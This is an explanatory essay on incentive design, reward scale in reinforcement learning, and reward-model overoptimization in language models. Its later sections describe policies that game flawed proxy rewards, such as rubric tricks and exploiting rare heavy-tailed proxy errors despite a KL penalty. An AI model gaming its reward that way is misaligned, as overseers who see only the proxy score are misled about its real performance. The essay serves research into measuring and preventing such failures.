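The Stockholm bonus applied only to copies that customers paid for by phone, about 80% of sales. A seller could have earned a larger bonus without selling more copies, by persuading customers with cash to pay by phone. Cash sales didn't fall, so there is no sign that this happened on a large scale. But this temptation is common, because employers can usually measure only part of what they want.

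In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how paying for measured tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing, which the tests don't capture. This can happen even if the teachers are neither nervous nor cynical, because their time is limited and the bonus makes it more valuable to spend that time raising scores.

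A small example shows how a higher rate of pay can first raise output and then destroy it. A worker chooses a quantity *q* and a quality *s*, and the effort costs

*q*²/2 + *s*²/2 + 0.5*qs*

The last term means that the more the worker does of one, the harder it is to do more of the other. The employer pays *b* for each unit of quantity. Nobody pays for quality, but the worker takes some pride in it and values each unit at 1. The worker therefore chooses *q* and *s* to make *bq* + *s*, minus the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of either is worth exactly what it costs:

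*b* = *q* + 0.5*s*  and  1 = *s* + 0.5*q*

Solving these gives *q* = (*b* − 0.5)/0.75 and *s* = (1 − 0.5*b*)/0.75, for rates *b* between 0.5 and 2. Suppose output is worth *q* times *s*, so a large amount of useless work is worth nothing.

| Pay per unit, *b* | Quantity, *q* | Quality, *s* | Value of output, *q* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
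| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At low rates, the worker does careful work but too little of it, so a raise helps. Above 1.25, the loss of quality outweighs the gain in quantity. At a rate of 2, the worker produces twice as much as at the peak, but all of it is worthless. The sum of *q* and *s* keeps rising down the table, so an observer would see the worker trying harder at each higher rate. An employer who pays the wages should stop before 1.25, because near the peak a higher rate adds almost nothing to output but still adds to the wage bill.

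The result depends on quantity and quality competing for effort. Without the term 0.5*qs*, quality would stay at 1 at any pay rate, and output would rise with *b*. The result also depends on quality being essential. If output were worth *q* plus *s*, a higher pay rate would always raise that value. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure something important, a fixed wage or weak incentives for the measurable part may work better than strong incentives. Another solution is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

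### Bonuses in factories, schools and sales offices

Field experiments have found this trade-off in some workplaces but not in others. Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka tested for it with 126 workers in Chinese factories. A bonus for each unit raised quantity and lowered quality, as the theory predicts. The effects were much stronger among workers on a flat base wage than among those already on piece rates.

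In 2015, however, Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List reported experiments, including a field experiment, in which people on piece rates produced more and higher-quality work than people on a fixed wage. The researchers suggest that workers didn't know how closely the employer could check quality, and took the piece rate as a sign that it could check closely. If so, the benefit might fade once workers discovered that nobody was checking.

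Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied 100 primary schools in Kenya, a randomly chosen half of which offered teachers prizes based on exam results. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams.

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman tested teacher bonuses in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, comparing 200 schools that offered them with 100 that did not. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus, and on both questions that required understanding and questions they could answer by rote. Part of the reason may be that it is hard to drill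 pupils for questions that require understanding. The effort teachers put into mathematics and language probably also helped pupils in other subjects by improving their reading and arithmetic.

People can also improve their results on a measure without doing more of the work it is meant to track. Ian Larkin studied a large software company whose salespeople earned a higher commission rate the more they sold within a quarter. Two big deals in one quarter paid more than one in each of two quarters. Much of the salespeople's response was to move deals into whichever quarter paid them more, and they gave customers larger discounts to get them to sign in time. Larkin estimated that the resulting low prices cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

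### An attendance bonus that increased absence

In the cases so far, the measured result improved or appeared to. *When Bonuses Backfire* (Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2023) describes a bonus that made the measured result worse. A German supermarket chain wanted its apprentices to miss fewer days. Throughout 2018, some apprentices earned a point for every month without an unplanned absence. Three points were worth €60 in one group and an extra day of holiday in another. The cash bonus could reach €240 in total, more than a quarter of a typical month's pay. The researchers assigned whole stores at random, and their analysis covers 346 apprentices in 232 stores.

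The control group missed about 4.1% of working days. The cash bonus raised absence by 2.2 percentage points, or about 53%, which is more than five extra days a year. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 4.2 points, so the bonus may have raised absence only slightly or roughly doubled it. The holiday bonus had no clear effect, but that group had only 53 apprentices.

A flaw in the bonus's design does not seem to explain why apprentices on the cash bonus missed more days than the control group. An apprentice lost the whole month's point after one sick day, so staying at home longer put no further bonus at risk. Apprentices on the cash bonus did tend to be absent for longer within a month, and not clearly more often. But the control group had no bonus to lose on any day. Compared with that group, an apprentice who cared only about the money might have bunched absences into fewer months, but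 would have had no reason to miss more days in total.

Alfitian and colleagues think the bonus made absence seem more acceptable, which would make this a case of crowding out. In a survey after the experiment, apprentices on the cash bonus reported feeling less guilty about staying away when they were not ill and less bound by their contract to come in. The increase in absence came from first-year apprentices, who presumably knew least about the company's norms, and it continued after the bonus ended. This explanation is more tentative than the main result because the researchers did not preregister the analysis and only 104 apprentices answered the survey.

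The survey also gives reason to doubt that attendance was worth rewarding. In the control group, 74% of apprentices completely agreed that they sometimes came to work ill, compared with 54% of those on the cash bonus. Some of the extra absences may therefore have kept sick people away from customers and colleagues.

Other attendance bonuses have reduced absence. Alfitian and colleagues cite a field experiment by Esther Duflo and others with teachers in India. The teachers missed about 35% of days before the experiment, and far fewer once their pay depended on coming in. Absence was already so common that a bonus could hardly make it seem more acceptable.

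### The same worker with a better measure

The supermarket's bonus apparently failed because of what it led people to think, but the reward in the worked example fails without changing how the worker thinks. The worker values quality at 1 throughout, never gets nervous and draws no conclusions from the employer's offer. To see how much the result depends on the measure, suppose the employer can pay for the value of finished output, *q* times *s*, instead of quantity alone. The same worker then produces output worth 0.89 at a rate of 1, and 3.9 at a rate of 1.25. Output keeps rising with pay up to a rate of 1.5, where this simple model breaks down because the worker would want to do an unlimited amount of work.

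Employers can rarely measure the value of work precisely, but they can sometimes make workers pay for mistakes. Safelite, a windshield company, paid installers piece rates but required them to redo faulty work in their own time and pay for the replacement glass, so rushing a job could cost them money.

The harm in the example comes from raising one reward relative to another, not from the size of the rewards. If *b* doubled and the worker also came to value quality twice as much, both *q* and *s* would double and output would quadruple. The same arithmetic applies to anything that divides limited effort according to what earns the most, including a system trained on a proxy reward that omits part of what its designer wants.

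## How large rewards destabilize reinforcement learning

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies each policy's total reward across all steps by that number.

If the training objective contains only the reward, without terms such as a KL penalty or a bonus for varied behaviour, scaling the rewards can only affect whether training finds the best policy, and how quickly.

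### Committing too early

Two actions are enough to show how training can go wrong. Suppose action A pays 1, action B pays 0.9, and the policy starts by choosing each half the time. The policy keeps a score for each action, θA and θB, and chooses B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θB − θA))

The learning rate is 0.1 and there is no baseline. If the policy draws B first, the basic training update raises B's score by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 and lowers A's by the same amount. The gap of 0.09 raises B's probability to 0.52. This update favors the worse action, but the policy will still try A almost half the time.

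With rewards of 100 and 90, the same draw creates a gap of 9 and raises B's probability to 0.9999. The policy now tries A about once in 8,100 draws. It has correctly learned that B is good, but it has little chance of learning that A is better.

| Rewards for A and B | Baseline | Advantage of B | B's probability after one draw of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9 | None | +0.9 | 0.52 |
| 100, 90 | None | +90 | 0.9999 |
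| 1, 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.499 |
| 100, 90 | 95 | −5 | 0.38 |

Waiting helps less than one might hope, because each draw of B makes A a little rarer. After *n* more draws of B, A's chance is roughly 1 in 8,100 + 18*n*, so the probability that a million more draws will not include A is about 65%. Yet a single draw of A would reverse the preference, since its reward of 100 would move the gap by about 20 points in A's favor.

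A baseline halfway between the two rewards solves the problem. B now has a negative advantage, so drawing it makes it less likely, and drawing A first would change the policy in the same way. With this baseline, larger rewards help because they shift the policy clearly towards A after one draw, while the small rewards hardly move it. But a training program has to estimate its baseline from experience. If the estimate starts near zero and all rewards are positive, the first updates will favour whichever actions are drawn.

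### How large a step is safe

In this example, multiplying the rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100, because the update uses only their product. Research on learning rates therefore also applies to reward size, at least for updates this simple.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call a policy's premature certainty about an action "committal" behaviour. They tested natural policy gradient, a method that takes larger steps for actions the policy rarely chooses, on a problem with two actions that gave rewards of 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, so either action was reinforced when chosen. In 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the action with a reward of 0. They also proved that such a policy can keep choosing the worse action forever.

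Noise in the updates doesn't explain these failures, although engineers usually add baselines to reduce it. In a problem with three actions, Chung and colleagues compared baselines set half a point above and half a point below the least noisy value, which made the updates equally noisy. Every run found the best action with the higher baseline, but some runs ended on the second-best action with the lower one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that reducing the policy's commitment to an action may matter more than reducing noise.

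Ordinary policy gradient, the method in the worked example, commits to an action more slowly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures how fast a method commits by assuming that it draws the same action forever. Under ordinary policy gradient, the total probability of the other actions then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of draws, as A's probability does above. This is slow enough that the policy eventually tries another action. In *Small steps no more*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) proved that this method eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate if no two actions have the same average reward.

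Reaching the best action can take a long time. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice among four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million steps. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs found the best action. At a rate of 100, one run in ten was still stuck on a worse action at the end, and at 1,000, three were. But most of the other runs at these high rates got closer to optimal performance, and did so sooner, than the runs at low rates. Large steps therefore usually help but occasionally fail badly, and an engineer who trains only one system may not notice the risk.

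Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives a learning rate that is low enough to be safe. For rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action grows only slowly with time if the learning rate is at most

Δmin² / (120 × Δmax × log(*nk*))

Here *n* is the number of rounds, *k* is the number of actions, and Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest differences in reward between the best action and a worse one. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.9 over 10,000 rounds, the limit on the learning rate is about 0.00008. Rewards a hundred times larger would require a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

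The factor of 120 comes from the method of proof, so higher learning rates may work in practice. Lattimore's companion paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), cites a less strict limit from earlier research, in which the guarantee can fail once the learning rate exceeds the gap between the best and second-best actions. Both are 0.1 in the worked example, so the original rewards are at this limit and the larger ones exceed it a hundredfold.

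The squared gap between the best two actions matters more in Lattimore's formula than the constant 120. When those two actions are nearly equal and the others are much worse, a learning rate proportional to the squared gap can be too high if the constant of proportionality is large, and losses then accumulate at a steady rate. Halving the gap may therefore require a learning rate a quarter as large. Large rewards are most dangerous when other actions are nearly as good as the best one.

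### Value predictions, gradients and optimizers

Many real systems also contain a second network that can fail, the critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. The critic is trained to reduce its squared error. If rewards grow tenfold while its predictions still start near zero, the errors grow tenfold and the squared errors a hundredfold. In systems where the critic and the policy share parameters, the critic's updates can overwhelm the policy's. In others, the policy learns from the critic's estimates, so large errors in them push it toward worse actions.

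The totals a critic must predict can be much larger than any single reward. If every step gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, an endless series of these rewards has a total value of 100. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that adding a constant to every reward also makes prediction harder, because the critic must then estimate how long the task will last.

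Large errors produce large gradients, and one large update can change the network's response to situations unrelated to the error. Many engineers therefore shorten any gradient above a certain length. This limits the size of the update, but it also lets one large reward reduce the effect of the others. If a rare, large reward contributes a gradient of length 100 and an ordinary success contributes one of length 1, shortening their total to length 1 leaves the ordinary success with about a hundredth of its original influence.

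Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. If all rewards are ten times larger from the start, this division cancels most of the difference. But a single unusually large reward can cause one oversized step followed by a long period of slow learning. If every gradient has size 1 until a single one, in the same direction, has size 100, that step is about 3.3 times the normal length with Adam's usual settings. The running average then falls slowly, which makes the following steps too short. They are about a third of the normal length 50 updates later, and still less than half after 1,000.

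Large rewards can also damage the network. Some networks use units whose output levels off when their input is large, which makes the gradient almost vanish. Others use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A bad gradient step can leave a ReLU at zero for every input, so it stops learning. Clare Lyle and colleagues have linked very large prediction targets to a broader loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new.

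In a real system, changing the reward scale is not quite the same as changing the learning rate. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), which describes training robot controllers, reports that multiplying the reward term by 0.05 did a lot to keep training stable in simulation. This lowered the maximum expected total reward from about 20 to about 1. Lowering the learning rate instead would not have been equivalent, because the rewards also interact with weight decay, a rule that continually shrinks the network's parameters.

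### Experiments that changed only the scale

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains the simplest experiment of this kind. A system with a policy and a critic learned to move right along a short track, where it lost a point for moving left. The experiment multiplied all rewards by various constants, trained 20 copies of the system at each setting for 5,000 steps, and scored them on the original rewards. Performance fell rapidly when the constant was much larger or much smaller than 1. Adjusting the learning rate for each scale could have prevented this drop on such a small task, but according to the paper, that is not enough for larger tasks.

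Earlier work had already found that the effect of rescaling rewards varies a lot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments with DDPG, an algorithm that uses a critic to learn continuous movements. On a simulated running robot, DDPG failed to learn when rewards were multiplied by less than 0.01, so in this case small rewards did the harm. Other environments and scales gave inconsistent results. Adding a layer that standardises the network's internal signals also changed the effect of scaling, which suggests that the network was part of the cause.

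*Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) reports the opposite problem with the same algorithm, which learned inefficiently when rewards were around 100. *ANS* (2018), by contrast, found that larger rewards generally improved learning in networks made of ReLUs, although smaller ones usually work better with units whose output levels off, so no single reward size is right for all networks. In those experiments, changing the learning rate and the reward scale had opposite effects on how many units died.

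*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) reports a more realistic test, in which systems were trained to defend a simulated company network. A defender lost between 0.1 and 1 point when an attacker took control of a machine, depending on the machine's importance, and 10 points when the attacker disrupted the main server. There were two attackers, one that knew the network's layout in advance and one that had to explore it. The researchers trained 15 defenders against each attacker for every version of the penalties. The table shows average scores over 100 steps, calculated with the original penalties regardless of which version was used in training. Scores closer to zero are better.

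| Penalties during training | Informed attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All ten times larger | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| All ten times smaller | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| Smallest unchanged, others ten times larger | −15.7 | −42.2 |

Multiplying every penalty by ten did not detectably harm the final scores, and it sped up early learning against the informed attacker. Dividing the penalties by ten slowed learning and produced a much worse defender against the exploring attacker. Bates and colleagues think the smaller penalties gave too weak a signal. The training objective also included a fixed bonus for varied behaviour, which may have counted for too much once the penalties shrank.

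The last row changes the relative sizes of the penalties, so it is not a pure rescaling. The defender may have concentrated on preventing failures with large penalties and neglected those with small ones. The scores over shorter episodes fit this explanation. Between steps 50 and 100, the defender lost about half a point per step, compared with 0.16 for one trained on the original penalties. That looks more like frequent small penalties than repeated 10-point penalties for a disrupted server.

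### Experiments that changed more than the scale

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, looked for a point at which harsher penalties stop helping. A simulated robot arm had to slide a puck to a target and lost one point for every step until it succeeded. They added extra penalties at randomly chosen steps before success. Extra penalties of 1 point helped more as they became more frequent. Extra penalties of 5 points gave the best overall result when they occurred at about half of those steps, but performance slowly declined when they became more frequent.

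This has a different meaning from the rise and fall in performance that some psychologists expect from arousal, although it looks similar. The extra penalties before success widened the gap between failing and succeeding, so they did more than multiply the rewards. The training method also rewrote about 80% of stored attempts as if the robot had been aiming for wherever the puck ended up, and the penalties did not apply to the rewritten attempts.

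The evidence is also thin, because Vargas and colleagues trained with only one random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's starting parameters. Henderson and colleagues showed that relying on one seed can be misleading. They trained ten copies of a system that differed only in their seeds and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

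*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) separates the size of rewards from another problem that is easy to confuse with it. The researchers trained a system to control a puzzle-solving program. In each round, the system chose how many variants of the best solution so far the program would generate. The system's reward was the improvement in the solution minus the number of variants tested. Bigger puzzles allowed more variants, which made the possible penalties much larger.

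The researchers tried dividing the reward by the size of the puzzle and, separately, subtracting a constant from it. They trained ten systems for each combination of reward and puzzle size. The table shows the average number of tests the best policies from training needed to solve the puzzle, so lower numbers are better.

| Puzzle size | Original reward | Divided by puzzle size | Original minus 5 | Near-optimal policy |
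|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 271 | 255 | 250 | 246 |
| 100 | 644 | 584 | 552 | 531 |
| 200 | 1,409 | 1,364 | 1,134 | 1,122 |
| 300 | 2,500 | 2,078 | 1,835 | 1,725 |

Dividing the reward helped, as one would expect if its size were the problem, but the systems still got worse as training went on. At puzzle size 100, 29% of the policies saved throughout training came close to a good reference policy, compared with 9% of those saved in the last quarter. Subtracting 5 from the reward worked better than dividing it at every puzzle size, even though subtracting made most of the rewards larger in absolute value.

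Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the systems had explored too little. They kept choosing a single variant per round, which carries only a small immediate penalty but makes slow progress. The system's predictions start near zero, so when almost every reward is well below zero, untried options look better than those it has tried. The subtraction also takes 5 points from every round's reward, which discourages solving the puzzle in many small rounds, so exploration may not be the whole explanation. On puzzles of size 500 to 2,000, combining division with a subtraction that adapted to typical rewards did worse than the subtraction alone.

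Scale also matters when a system receives two kinds of reward. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) tested weights from 0.01 to 100 on a bonus for exploring. Many of these weights led to much lower scores or prevented the system from learning at all. A bonus that is too large can distract a system from its task, while one that is too small may leave it unable to find the task's reward.

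### Reward size in language models

Experiments with language models rarely isolate the effect of overall reward scale, because common training methods remove it. GRPO, for example, compares a group of answers to the same question and divides each answer's advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, so reward size matters almost only through the relative sizes of the reward's different parts.

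In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to teach language models to call external tools such as search engines. A model earned up to 1 point for putting its answer in the right format, and between −3 and 3 points depending on how correct its tool calls were. In one variation, correct calls earned at most 1 point throughout training. In another, the maximum was 1 point for the first 30 training steps, then jumped back to 3 while the format reward halved. A third version shifted the balance gradually over all of training. The table gives the percentage of correct results on a standard test of tool use.

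| Model | Original | Equal maximums | Abrupt change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.2 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 53.0 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 44.1 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

Giving the harder part of the task a larger share of the reward helped all three models. Qian and colleagues also conclude that abrupt changes in reward scale disrupt learning, since the gradual schedule did better every time. But the abrupt schedule also ended with a much lower weight on format, which could account for some of the difference. A fair test would start and end both schedules with the same weights.

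Language models may also commit too early. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined why their answers often lose variety during training. Models lost the most variety when trained only on pieces of text with zero or positive advantage, and kept it high when trained only on pieces with zero or negative advantage. This resembles the two-action example, where variety disappeared because every draw had a positive advantage. However, the comparison changed which text the models learned from, not the size of the reward, so it supports only part of the analogy.

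Dividing by the spread of rewards can itself turn small differences into large updates. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half the answers are wrong, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1. If only one is wrong, its advantage is about −2.6. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) found that training on easy problems, where nearly all answers are correct, was more stable and effective without this division. It also found that when rewards were on a larger scale, dividing by the spread across a whole batch of questions gave steadier improvement than dividing by the spread within a single group of answers.

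*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Language-model agents earned a reward for completing a task and a much smaller one for correctly predicting what would happen next. Early in training, all the attempts in a group often failed, so their rewards differed only in the small prediction reward. These differences would have produced advantages of about ±0.1 without the division, but with it the advantages were between 5 and 9 in either direction.

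The agents drifted towards familiar situations that were easy to predict, which led to more failures and made the prediction reward even more dominant. Every run collapsed, at all three model sizes. A model with 4 billion parameters reached its best validation score, 34.4, at step 25 and scored zero from step 85. Using 4, 8 or 16 attempts per group did not prevent the collapse. A smaller prediction reward probably would not have prevented it either, because when every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the spread of rewards cancels the prediction reward's weight.

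## How reward scale drives overoptimization of an imperfect reward

So far, reward scale has mattered only because it could stop training from finding the best policy. With a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point, multiplying the rewards also changes which policy is best. If the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, the new best policy can be worse for the designer, even if training finds it. Researchers call this overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while performance on the true objective gets worse.

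### Why doubling the reward is the same as halving the penalty

The KL divergence between a policy π and its starting policy π0 is

KL = Σ π(*y*) × log(π(*y*)/π0(*y*))

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. Suppose a policy stops giving the answers that used to make up half its output, and gives all the others twice as often. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is then log 2, or about 0.69.

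Training with a penalty tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π0(*y*)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

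π\*(*y*) ∝ π0(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

The reward and β appear only as a ratio, so doubling every reward gives the same best policy as halving β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this solution to Todorov and Kappen's work on control theory in the 2000s and says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

For two answers equally likely at the start, the formula gives odds of exp(Δ*r*/β) in favor of the higher-scoring one, where Δ*r* is the difference between their rewards. With a difference of 1 and β = 1, the policy chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by five raises this to 99.3%. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the same formula to image generators, points out that the higher-scoring answer need not be the better one. If the proxy ranks the two wrongly, a larger reward makes the policy choose the worse answer more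 often.

The same reasoning applies to entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for varied behaviour. Apart from a constant, such a bonus is a KL penalty for departing from a uniformly random policy. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) notes that the amount of exploration depends on the ratio of the bonus's weight to the reward scale. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced a widely used algorithm with such a bonus and found that only the reward scale needed tuning and that the best scale differed between tasks.

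This equivalence describes the best policy, which training may not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a single run under a weak penalty with a chain of runs under a stronger one, where each run used the previous result as its new starting policy. In theory, *k* runs at β should produce the same policy as one run at β/*k*, because the exponential factors multiply. The two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but the chain achieved a significantly higher true reward, so the true reward depends on how the policy is trained as well as on the theoretical optimum.

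The equivalence also fails for methods such as GRPO that divide advantages by their spread. Multiplying the reward by ten then changes nothing, while dividing β by ten still weakens the penalty. GRPO's usual penalty also differs from the KL penalty above. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), developers who switch to that KL penalty and stop dividing by the spread get a solution similar to the exponential one.

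### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers need to know the true objective to detect overoptimization, and having people judge enough answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

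They optimised the proxy reward with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, and with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the original policy is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the output moved further from the starting policy. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

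best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constant *a* reflects the early gains, and *b* reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws erode those gains. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

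Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger language model used as the policy started from a better score and had less to gain, but its score peaked at nearly the same point.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of distance without varying the reward scale. The link between the two comes from the exponential formula. Most of their reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty, so the distance grew as training continued. When they added a penalty, the gold score levelled off earlier but followed the same curve, much as it would have if they had stopped training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Without a penalty, even small rewards can lead to overoptimization if training goes on long enough.

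### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that proxy rewards under the starting policy follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and that β = 0.707. When every reward is multiplied by *k*, the best policy's bell curve has the same width as the starting policy's, but its centre is *k*/β higher. The KL divergence is half the square of that shift, so its square root, *d*, is *k*/(β√2), which equals *k* for this β. Suppose also that the true reward follows Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5.

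| Reward scale, *k* | Equivalent β without scaling | Average proxy reward, original units | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 0.26 | 3.8 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0.10 | 10.5 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 14.1 | −1.51 |

Larger rewards improve the policy up to a scale of about 2.7. At 7.4, the policy is no better than before training, and at 10 it is clearly worse. The proxy reward improves steadily as the scale increases, so an engineer who watched only the proxy would miss the decline.

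In every row, training finds exactly the policy that maximizes its objective, so the unstable updates of the previous section are not involved. A larger β would help in the last row, but smaller steps or a better optimizer would not.

The example combines the exponential formula, which describes an ideal policy, with a curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to policies partway through training. That curve need not apply to the ideal policy. It is also unrealistic very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The example shows how a tenfold increase in reward could turn a gain into a loss, but it can't be used to predict the reward scale at which this would happen in a real system.

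### The same pattern with newer rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. It used judgements from the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions. A cheap judge supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to questions from another source. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run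 on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge's scores fell while the other judge's rose. Greater strictness alone doesn't explain this, because it would have made the stronger judge's scores lower throughout. Continued training on a flawed reward was enough to cause the decline. The reward scale cannot have caused it, because Yang and colleagues used GRPO, which cancels the scale.

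Ignoring about half of the criteria, chosen at random at each step, reduced the damage. The peak score on science questions changed little, but the average score over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, no longer earns reward at every step.

Gao and colleagues had found that training the proxy on more comparisons helped, but they could not find a neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

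√min(log *M*, *K*)

The argument treats training as choosing the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The highest of *n* draws rises only with the square root of log *n*, so each further improvement takes many more draws. The gain is determined by the tighter of two limits. The KL limit restricts how selective the policy can be, and the number of comparisons restricts how many draws it can tell apart.

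Aouad and colleagues tested the claim about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57% for *M* itself. Log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Their 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%.

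By this rule, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million justifies twice the KL divergence. In the worked example, the reward scale would be only 1.41 times as large. The rule gives a stopping point for optimization but doesn't predict how bad the results become beyond it, which depends on the kind of mistakes the proxy makes.

### Errors that defeat the penalty

A KL penalty is meant to limit how far a policy shifts toward answers that the proxy badly overrates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, unlike a light-tailed one such as a bell curve, the chance of an error larger than *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

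Suppose the proxy overrates an answer from the starting policy by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*³. A policy that gives such answers a fraction 10/*t* of the time, and otherwise matches the starting policy, would raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 points, whatever the value of *t*.

| Size of error exploited, *t* | Share of answers that exploit it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
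| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The penalty almost disappears as the errors become more extreme, because the policy has to exploit them so rarely. With a bell curve of variance 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 50. The policy in the bottom row earns its 10 points while giving ordinary answers 99.999% of the time, so it is hardly more useful than it was before training. This outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart" after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

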